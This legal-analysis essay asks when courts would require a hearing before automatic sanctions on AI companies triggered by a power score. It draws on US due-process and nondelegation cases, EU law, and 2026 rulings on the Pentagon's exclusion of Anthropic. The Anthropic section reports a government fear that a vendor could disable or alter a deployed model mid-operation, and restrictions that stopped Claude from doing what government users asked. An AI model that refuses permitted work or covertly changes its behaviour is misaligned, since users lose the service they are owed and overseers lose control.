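Two years after *Dixon*, the Court upheld an automatic sanction that did not rest on earlier court proceedings. Massachusetts suspended the licence of anyone who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. Donald Montrym refused one, spoke to a lawyer about 20 minutes later and then asked for the test, but the police declined. A court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but the registrar of motor vehicles, who had no discretion, still suspended his licence for 90 days.

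In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state could suspend a driver's licence for refusing a breath test before holding a hearing. The majority thought an officer's sworn report, with a second officer as witness, was reliable enough to justify suspension until a hearing. It noted that the facts were simple, the suspension could last at most 90 days, and a driver could request a hearing at a registry office as soon as he handed in his licence. It also expected that requiring a hearing first would lead more drivers to refuse the test and use the hearing to delay suspension. Justice Stewart, writing for the dissenters, objected that a later hearing could shorten a suspension but not undo it. He also doubted that there was an emergency, since a driver who took the test and failed it kept his licence.

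On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) that a hearing held after a suspension must be prompt and finish "without appreciable delay". John Barchi trained a harness-racing horse that finished second at a New York track and then tested positive for a drug. The state presumed, unless he could show otherwise, that he had drugged the horse or failed to guard it properly, and it suspended him for 15 days even though two lie-detector tests supported his denial. The Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing on the strength of an expert's test and the presumption. But it found the suspension unconstitutional because the law set no date for the later hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could easily serve the whole penalty before anyone heard his case.

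*Mackey* and *Barchi* would support a brief automatic sanction against an AI company if a competent and disinterested official had made the measurement and a hearing followed within days. They give less support to a long sanction based on a composite score. An officer can watch a driver refuse a test and a laboratory can retest a sample, but a rating of 82 for "public dependence" is an estimate that other experts might reasonably dispute.

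### Property that cannot flee

The Court was stricter when the government took land. In January 1985 police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in James Daniel Good's house in Hawaii, and he later pleaded guilty to a drug offence. Four and a half years after the search, federal prosecutors went to a magistrate without telling Good and got permission to seize the house and its four acres. They also redirected his tenants' rent of $900 a month to the government.

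Kennedy (1993), writing for a majority of five in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property*, held that Good should have had notice and a hearing before the government seized his house. Kennedy considered only the government's interest in seizing the house before a hearing, not its interest in eventually taking property used for drug crime, and he found no pressing need. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because the owner might have sailed it away or hidden it, but land "cannot abscond". Prosecutors could have filed a public notice of their claim to prevent a sale, or obtained a restraining order if Good seemed likely to damage the house. The Court therefore allowed the government to seize land without a hearing only if it showed that such milder measures would not work.

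A data centre can't be quickly moved out of the country either. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, are more like the yacht, because an employee could quickly and secretly copy them to another country. But an order forbidding the transfer would often deal with that risk while leaving the company's ownership intact. To justify an immediate sale on the ground that weights are easy to move, the government would need evidence that the company was likely to disobey such an order.

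### Emergencies

Governments may sometimes act before any hearing because waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health officers wanted to destroy poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company argued that the birds would stay in the same condition for three months, which left ample time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city, reasoning that somebody might remove the food in the meantime and that posting a guard would cost money and might not work. The Court largely let the legislature decide whether a prior hearing was necessary. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officers would then have to prove that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

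The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) applied similar reasoning to a food supplement. Federal law let officials seize many shipments of a product if they had probable cause to think that it was dangerous or that its label would materially mislead buyers. The Court saw no need for a hearing before the official made that finding, because the finding had no effect in itself and only started court proceedings in which the owner would have a full hearing.

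In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) the Court drew from its earlier cases three conditions for seizing property before a hearing. The seizure must be directly necessary to protect an important public interest. There must be a special need for very prompt action. A government official must determine, under a narrowly drawn statute, that the seizure is justified in the particular instance. An automatic trigger fits the last condition badly, because the legislature has decided in advance and nobody considers the particular company. *Mackey* weakens this objection because the registrar there had no choice, though a police officer had dealt with Montrym in person.

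### Whether corporate power can be an emergency

Corporate power usually grows too slowly to meet these conditions. Revenue, market share and public dependence tend to change over years, so a regulator that publishes quarterly scores can hold a hearing while a company's score rises from 70 to 90. Regulators may take over a failing bank before any hearing because depositors can empty a bank in days. If the legislature spent two years drafting the ladder and the regulator spent three months calculating the score, a judge would want to know why the sanction could not wait another 60 days for a hearing. Prosecutors could not adequately explain why the seizure of Good's house could not wait.

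The case for urgency relies on Stead and Hobbs's warning that extreme concentration may become irreversible. *North American Cold Storage* also helps the government, because Chicago did not have to prove that the poultry would spoil within hours. The case for urgency is much stronger after a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a company finishes training a model that can do most of its researchers' work, and its score rises from 72 to 93 in a week. If the model then helps to build a better one every month, the company's lead might become too large for anyone to challenge before a four-month hearing ends. A regulator that had planned to hold the hearing while the score climbed would not have had time.

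That would be a good reason to act quickly, but not to begin with a sale. Separating a large business takes months, and the company would keep its model and computing power in the meantime, so skipping a 60-day hearing would do little about the danger in the second week. A short halt or an order to preserve the status quo would address it sooner, and the regulator could lift either one if the score proved wrong. Under *Good*, the government would have to explain why these milder measures were inadequate. The emergency exception could therefore cover a brief halt after a well-documented jump without covering an immediate divestiture. The indicator would also have to register the jump promptly, which a score based on last year's revenue would not do.

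### What a later victory would restore

The three factors can lead to different answers for different rungs even if the score is equally unreliable at each. Suppose 5 per cent of scores wrongly trigger a sanction and a prior hearing would catch half of those mistakes. The hearing would prevent one mistaken sanction in every 40 cases. If the sanction is a $1 billion levy that the state refunds without interest after 18 months, a company that could have earned 5 per cent a year on the money loses about $75 million. The hearing is therefore worth about $1.9 million per case. If the sanction is a sale that permanently destroys $10 billion of value, the hearing is worth $250 million per case. Courts don't do this calculation, but it shows why reversibility matters so much.

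A levy is the easiest of the heavier remedies to impose before a hearing, because a refund with interest repairs most of the harm. In *McKesson Corp. v. Division of Alcoholic Beverages and Tobacco* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a state may collect a disputed tax before any hearing if it offers a meaningful remedy, such as a refund, if the tax proves unlawful. Congress has chosen to give federal income taxpayers more protection. As Kennedy noted in *Good*, the government must normally offer a hearing before it seizes a taxpayer's property, unless delay would jeopardise collection.

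A refund is less adequate for a company that is short of cash and has to cancel a training run or sell assets to pay. Such a company should at least be able to ask for a postponement. The regulator also should not keep the money for its own budget. Kennedy worried about the government's financial interest in forfeitures and quoted a 1990 memo in which the Attorney General urged prosecutors to increase them to meet a budget target. He thought a neutral hearing was particularly important when the government had such an interest.

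Whether a hearing must come before the access duty takes effect depends on what rivals receive. If they rent computing time, the regulator can end the arrangement after a successful challenge, and the company can claim the value of the lost hours. Training data and model weights are different because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and a rival may already have used them to improve its own models. A hearing would probably be necessary before a company had to hand these over. The regulator could shorten the delay by having the company deposit the material with a neutral custodian during the hearing.

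**Divestiture.** A later hearing is hardest to justify for a forced sale. By the time a company proved that its true score was 88, the buyer might have merged the division into its own business, and many of the researchers might have left. A court could award money but could hardly reassemble the old company. This makes the sale a final deprivation in Powell's sense, so some hearing would have to come first. In *Ralls*, a 2014 case about the forced sale of wind-farm companies, an appeals court applied that requirement even to a presidential order based on national security.

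The hearing before a sale need not be a full trial. The company would mainly need the means to check its score and a chance to question whoever produced the disputed figures. The hearing might take several weeks, which the regulator could use to plan the sale. Once the company's score reached 90, a sensible statute would forbid the company to move the relevant assets, but would order the sale only after the hearing.

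### The right to be heard in Europe

European Union law expressly requires a hearing before the sanction, and authorities must justify any exception. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard "before any individual measure which would affect him or her adversely is taken". The article binds EU institutions, and the Court of Justice applies an equivalent general principle to national authorities acting under EU law. Because the right concerns individual measures, a company could not use it to demand a hearing on legislation that set the divestiture level at 90. The company probably could demand a hearing before the Commission decided that it had reached that level, even if the Commission had no choice about the consequence.

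The Charter allows the legislature to limit this right by law if the limit is proportionate and respects the right's essence. In *Kadi* (2008) the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could freeze a suspected terrorist financier's assets without warning, because he might otherwise have moved them. It still annulled the freeze because the EU had not shown him the evidence against him, even afterwards. In a 2011 case about the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, the Court required a hearing before the EU decided to *continue* a freeze, because surprise no longer served any purpose. Surprise would rarely help a regulator that publishes a company's score every quarter. In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court also considered prior notice necessary before the Treasury cut an Iranian bank off from the British financial market.

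A levy is easier to impose before a hearing. *Kamino* (2014), a dispute over Dutch customs duties, allows an authority to demand payment first if the payer can be heard afterwards and can have the demand suspended in the meantime. The Court added that a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if the outcome could otherwise have been different. Under a fixed rule, this could be a serious obstacle for a company seeking annulment. A company whose true score was 91 might prove that it was never heard and still lose, much as ByteDance did when the Commission failed to disclose one of its points.

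European practice also suggests that a prior hearing can be quick. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must give a gatekeeper at least 14 days to comment on its preliminary findings, even when the Commission wants urgent interim measures to prevent serious and irreparable damage.

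## The 2026 court rulings on excluding Anthropic from government work

In 2026 two US courts ruled on whether the government could exclude Anthropic from government work without hearing from it first. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government responded with a series of bans. A judge in California held that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer beforehand, while an appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a chance afterwards was enough. Officials decided on these bans themselves, without using any indicator or score, but the rulings still show how courts approach a sudden and expensive measure against an AI company.

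### The bans

The Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. President Trump used social media to announce a ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, and Hegseth announced another a little over an hour later. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March, that designated it a "supply chain risk" under two different statutes.

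| Act | What it forbade | Chance to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out | None |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | None |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, 3 March | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Appeal within 30 days, with the ban already in effect |
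| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, 3 March | Department contracts with Anthropic, and contractors' use of its products in work for the Department | Reconsideration, with the ban already in effect |

Hegseth's post had the widest reach. Under it, as the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out, a company that used Claude only to run its customer-service chatbot could not have remained a defence contractor. The Department later conceded that no statute authorised this. Anthropic estimated that the bans together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

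### What the government usually owes

Earlier cases had settled what process the government normally owes a company before acting against it on national-security grounds. The most relevant to divestiture is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four Oregon wind-farm companies with sites near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the deal, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and explained in writing why it thought the purchase was harmless. But nobody had told it what the government was worried about, so it had to guess which points to address.

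The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could keep classified material secret and did not have to hold a trial-like hearing. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could receive this process, and the two sides settled in 2015.

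On 18 August 2026 the same court applied a similar minimum in *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, a decision the Northern District of California quotes at length. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply. The case is especially relevant to automatic remedies because a listed company automatically became ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance, but the finding that triggered this still required a hearing.

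### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked both announcements and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government in a final judgment on 27 August. In her March order, quoted in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she called the President's ban "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". Due process was only one of several grounds for the result. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the terms of section 3252. She left the Department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

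Lin first had to identify what the government had taken away. She didn't decide whether Anthropic had a property interest in its contracts. She relied instead on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to a reputation counts as a loss of liberty if the government also removes a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, officials could publicly name someone as an excessive drinker and thereby make it illegal to sell that person alcohol. Anthropic had suffered the stigma of an official label meant for adversaries of the United States, and had lost the right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as everyone else. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but its evidence came from April and June, when Lin's order was already blocking the bans.

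She then considered the second *Mathews* factor, whether a hearing would have prevented a mistake. The Department's entire analysis was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after the announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Department must test and approve any new model that replaces it.

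The Department did not dispute this evidence in court. It argued instead that future models might contain hidden flaws, although the Department would decide whether to deploy those models. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Department had asked.

Lin also found no urgency. A warning would not have defeated the purpose, as it would with an asset freeze, and the Department invoked national security only in general terms. It also had no need for secrecy, since it later filed its whole record on the public docket. Lin accepted that many section 3252 designations would be lawful without a prior hearing, because the target would be a foreign adversary with no due-process rights or the danger would be immediate. But Anthropic was a domestic company with a large federal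 business, and the Department had shown no emergency.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately because Congress requires those challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the designation. An agency head who determines that an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action may delay both, but must then provide them as soon as practicable. Hegseth made that determination on 3 March, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

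In its first decision, on 8 April, the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court rejected the due-process claim because the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, also thought the Department had ample grounds for its decision. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once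 stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

This reasoning made the mistake in Michael's memo much less important. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also treated any procedural shortfalls as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

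The later hearing was not especially quick. The court's docket shows that Anthropic reported receiving the Department's decision on reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the ban began and about two weeks after the judges heard oral argument. In *Barchi*, a shorter delay violated due process because the horse trainer's suspension could end before a decision. The ban on Anthropic had no end date, so a successful challenge could still have restored its eligibility.

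Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she believed Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Her objection to the majority's reading of the statute does little to settle when a hearing must take place, because if she is right, the designation was unlawful however much process Anthropic received.

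On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full court, to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due-process precedents. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the section 4713 ban remains in force alongside a permanent injunction in California (National Law Review 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*).

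### Whether the rulings can be reconciled

The two results are compatible. Section 3252 covers only the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" and has an express procedure for urgent cases. The actions Lin reviewed were also much broader. They included the ban on all federal use and the boycott by defence contractors, and the two announcements offered no hearing at any time. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from one department's supply chain, with reconsideration afterwards.

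The courts' conclusions about urgency are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both letters on the same date, about the same company and the same dispute. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received them, Michael emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. If it could safely keep using Claude for six months, it could probably have taken a week to consider Anthropic's reply. The Department could answer that it urgently needed to stop new uses during a conflict, even if removing the old ones took time. That is a reasonable argument for pausing new contracts, but a weaker one for a ban with no end date.

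The harmless-error point also fits awkwardly with *Ralls*. A company that knows the government's reasons can respond to them, and it is hard to know in advance that no response would work. An official who has already called his decision final will naturally say that nothing could have changed it. Still, the D.C. Circuit's judgment is the weightier precedent for now, because it binds later panels of that court unless the full court overturns it, while Lin's binds no other judge.

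### What carries over to an automatic trigger

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the invented statute only limited support. In both cases the government was a customer, and everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Department could stop buying Claude. A levy, a halt on training or a forced sale would affect a company's dealings with everyone else, so the government could not defend it as a choice of supplier. The court was also reluctant to interfere with military decisions during a conflict, and a regulator that publishes quarterly power scores could rarely claim the same deference.

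Much of Lin's reasoning doesn't carry over either. She examined whether officials had good grounds to distrust Anthropic, a question that a rule based only on a score leaves out. (Whether a fixed rule also prevents retaliation depends on who controls the formula.)

The minimum process required in *Ralls* and *Hesai* applies more easily to a score, because a score can rest on a factual mistake, as Michael's memo did. The regulator would therefore have to show the company the evidence behind its score, including some of its rivals' confidential data, before acting. The exception for classified information may not cover trade secrets, but the regulator could show them to the company's outside lawyers on condition that the lawyers keep them secret.

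The harmless-error argument and the similar EU rule in *Kamino* would be easier to apply under a fixed rule. Nobody can be certain what Hegseth would have done after reading a good reply, but a court can recalculate a score and check whether it still exceeds the threshold.

The stigma-plus doctrine could matter most for the mildest remedies, such as required disclosure. If the regulator also published a list of "dangerously powerful" companies and barred them from federal contracts, the label and the bar together would probably give those companies a right to be heard. A company facing a forced sale, the most severe remedy, would not need the doctrine because the sale takes its property.

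Section 4713 also offers a possible model for urgent cases. A legislature could let the regulator impose a temporary halt first and hear the company as soon as practicable afterward, if an official finds that that particular company's case is urgent. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives much less support to ordering an immediate sale, because the ban it upheld was reversible. *Ralls* is the closer precedent for divestiture.

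## Who may set the number and change it

A company that scores 91 can argue at a hearing that the regulator miscounted its chips, but not that the formula gives chips too much weight. It therefore matters who writes the formula and who can change it later. In the United States, the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing that power on. This limits how far Congress can let others set or change the formula.

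Every statute leaves details for someone to fill in, so courts ask whether Congress has given that person or agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the statute must make clear which general policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance when the agency's decisions will affect the whole economy than when the agency only has to decide which grain facilities count as "country elevators."

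Statutes rarely fail this test. The Court has struck down only two, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but gave no standard for when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, with little guidance beyond the goal of reviving the economy. But the Court has accepted instructions to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. It also let an agency decide whether a company's structure distributed voting power unfairly among its investors. That standard is hardly more precise than a reasonable definition of concentrated AI power would be.

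### A number written into the statute

The invented statute is easiest to defend if Congress itself writes the formula, the levels and the consequences. The main precedent is *Field v. Clark* (1892). Congress had let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the country free of duty, but it told the President to suspend the exemption for any producing country he found to be taxing American goods unfairly, and it listed the duties that would then apply. Importers argued that this made the President a lawmaker. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because Congress had decided what would happen and the President only determined whether the condition had been met.

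In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the decision that introduced the phrase "intelligible principle", the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the President change a tariff rate. Congress had set the tariff on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, at four cents a pound. The President could raise or lower it by up to half if he found this necessary to equalise production costs at home and abroad.

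An official who checks whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations needs less judgment than a President who decides whether a foreign tax is unfair. Congress could also copy the tariff law in *Hampton* by setting a threshold and letting an agency raise or lower it by up to half when specified data show that the technology has changed. That would probably satisfy even Justice Gorsuch, who wants much stricter limits on delegation. In his dissent, he viewed the *Hampton* law more favourably than the law at issue in *Consumers' Research* because the President could change the tariff only within numerical bounds and only if he found specific facts.

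The band would have to be wider for AI, though. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold raised to keep pace would reach a 50 per cent limit in about three and a half months.

### An agency that can move the threshold

*Consumers' Research* concerned an agency that could set a charge with no numerical limit. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue from interstate and international calls, and each company pays that percentage of its own revenue. The rate was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the charge was a tax and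 that Congress had to set either the rate or a cap.

Writing for a six-justice majority, Justice Kagan rejected the argument. The statute told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which she read as barring it from raising too much as well as too little. A numerical cap could be meaningless, because under the challengers' theory Congress could have satisfied the Constitution by letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion. Kagan thought it more important that the statute specified what the money was for. The FCC could subsidise only services that were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most households.

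The statute also described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advanced. The majority saw no constitutional problem with this, since a fixed definition would have become obsolete and the FCC had to apply the same criteria every time. By the same reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to revise an AI compute threshold periodically so that it continues to cover the most capable models, and a court could check whether a revision served that purpose.

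Bommasani and colleagues recommend going further and letting policymakers replace the metric itself when necessary. The statute would have to describe its target separately from the metric, because otherwise nobody could judge whether a new metric was suitable. A law that merely let the agency "adjust the level as it considers appropriate" would look more like the petroleum law that the Court struck down in 1935.

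Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, illustrates the critics' concern by citing the telephone charge, which rose from less than 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 without any change in the statute. Gorsuch acknowledged that shrinking telephone revenue explains part of the increase, but the fund's spending also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency levy a domestic tax at a rate that Congress had not set. Congress could easily meet this objection for the levy at 60 by writing the percentage into the statute, though the majority does not require it.

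### An agency that designs the index

An agency that chooses the components and weights of a power score has much more discretion than one that updates a single threshold. In the earlier example, changing only the weights moved one company from a levy to an access duty.

Gorsuch complained that the FCC had to balance principles that nobody could compare, which he likened to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The AI Power Disparity Index raises the same concern about the dimensions of power. Kagan's main answer was that the FCC did not have to balance its criteria for eligible services, because a service had to meet every one of them. That answer doesn't work for a weighted average, in which a high figure for computing can make up for a low one for market share. But she added that some balancing would be constitutional anyway.

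An agency-designed index would therefore probably survive if Congress named the components, explained what the score was meant to detect and limited the weights, for example to between 20 and 40 per cent for each of three components. Without such limits, an index that triggered disclosure would be much easier to defend than one that triggered divestiture, because Congress must give more guidance when it confers more power. The majority also left some room for future challenges by declining to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services. Gorsuch took this as a sign that even the majority doubted them.

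Courts would also defer less to the agency than they once did. Until 2024, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but now they decide for themselves what the statute means. If the statute required the agency to measure "control over computing", a court would decide whether that included chips a company leases to others. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that this change and the major questions doctrine (discussed below) made the Court more willing to leave the intelligible-principle test unchanged.

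### A score from a private body

Governments might prefer to get the score from a research group or a panel of experts, but this could be unconstitutional if it lets private people govern other private people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the companies bound by their decisions.

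Four years later the Court upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The telephone fund works similarly. A private company, owned by an association of carriers, estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. The FCC can revise these figures before it announces the charge and for 14 days afterwards.

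Consumers' Research objected that the FCC was just a rubber stamp. The majority thought it was enough that the private company's figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It also stressed that the company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear.

A private body may calculate a power score, but an official should adopt the result before it triggers a remedy. This adds little delay. A statute that ordered a sale whenever a named institute published a score above 90 would skip that step and invite comparison with *Carter Coal*, especially if the company's rivals had helped to choose the weights. That problem could easily arise with the AI Power Disparity Index, because its proposed panel would include industry experts.

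The official's approval might not cure every conflict of interest. Justice Gorsuch noted that most directors of the telephone fund's private administrator represent groups with a financial stake in the fund. He said this might raise a separate due-process problem, but the challengers had not pursued it. Justice Jackson, by contrast, doubted that the Constitution contains any independent rule against delegating power to private parties.

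### An official who answers to Congress

Another way to protect the measurement from political pressure is to give it to someone the President cannot dismiss. Congress tried this with the federal budget, but the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

A law signed in December 1985 capped the federal deficit for each year through 1991, when the cap was to reach zero. If the forecast deficit exceeded the cap by more than a specified amount, spending would be cut automatically, half from defence and half from other programmes. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and calculated the necessary cuts, then sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit agency. He reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions to the President. The President had to order exactly the cuts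 that the Comptroller General specified, and they took effect unless Congress reduced spending by other means first.

The lower court rejected the nondelegation challenge, finding that the law's definitions and standards gave officials enough guidance. The Supreme Court objected to the Comptroller General's role. The President appointed him, but only Congress could remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Court held that Congress cannot keep that kind of control over someone who carries out the law. Estimating the deficit counted as carrying out the law because it required independent judgment and determined what the President had to do. Seven justices agreed that the arrangement was invalid, though two of them gave different reasons.

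Under the law's fallback, Congress would vote on the cuts itself, so the trigger was no longer automatic. Later that month, GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), from the Comptroller General's own agency, noted that Congress was considering several replacements. In 1987 Congress gave the decisive estimate to the White House budget director, whom the President can dismiss.

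An AI statute would have the same defect if a congressional office produced the binding score. The office could still publish an advisory score, which would embarrass a regulator whose own figure was very different. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, raised a separate problem with independent commissions, whose members the President can dismiss only for good cause. He argued that broad delegations to these commissions leave no elected official accountable. He suggested either letting the President remove their members at will or applying a stricter nondelegation standard, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve the commissions' rules.

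### Finding a divestiture power in vague words

All of these designs assume that Congress has authorised the remedy. An agency might instead claim a divestiture power under an older or vaguer statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine, for example, to reject the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programmes.

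In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the most recent major test, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that a 1977 emergency law does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used the law, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The law does not mention tariffs or duties, and no earlier President had used it to impose any. The government also could not identify another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

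Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, thought it applied even to emergency laws and foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of the statute. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, and argued among other things for an exception to the doctrine in foreign affairs.

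If a statute told an agency to "regulate advanced AI in the public interest" and the agency ordered every company above 90 to sell its data centres, the agency would probably lose in court. The Chief Justice's group would require clearer statutory language because the sale would involve enormous sums and be unprecedented under the statute. Kagan's group would ask whether "regulate" normally includes ordering such a sale, and would probably say no. The dissenters' foreign-affairs exception would not help the agency against a domestic company unless the government could present the sale as a matter of national security.

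The levy would fail even more clearly, since the Court has said that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. A disclosure duty fits the ordinary meaning of "regulate" much better. Congress should therefore name each of the heavier remedies in the statute. Roberts gave examples of tariff laws that do this, including one that caps an import surcharge at 15 per cent and 150 days. If Congress clearly authorises divestiture, the major questions doctrine does not bar it, and the delegation only has to pass the intelligible-principle test.

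### The European version

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may empower the Commission to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and it cannot delegate its essential elements.

The AI Act uses this procedure for its threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, considering developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Ansari notes that the article provides no formula for doing so, and reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

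Even a tenfold increase in the threshold would probably count as non-essential, because the Act would still determine which models the threshold is meant to catch, which duties follow and how a company can claim an exception. The Commission could not use Article 51(3) to add a forced sale, because that power covers the thresholds and not their consequences.

If the legislature itself made a score of 90 trigger divestiture, that number might become an essential element of the law. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must make the political choices itself, and that rules which seriously interfere with fundamental rights may also require its involvement. Deciding which companies must give up property looks like a political choice. The Commission could probably still make technical adjustments, such as converting a computing threshold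 for a new type of chip.

Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated act. The US Congress cannot give either of its chambers a comparable veto, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). To reverse an agency's new weights, Congress would have to pass a law, which the President could veto.

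### Whether a fixed number prevents retaliation

Supporters can argue that fixed triggers protect companies from political revenge. An official who has to follow a score cannot punish a company for criticising the government or spare one whose chief executive is a friend of the President. A California judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for such criticism. Fixed triggers therefore have an advantage over a law that lets officials choose their targets.

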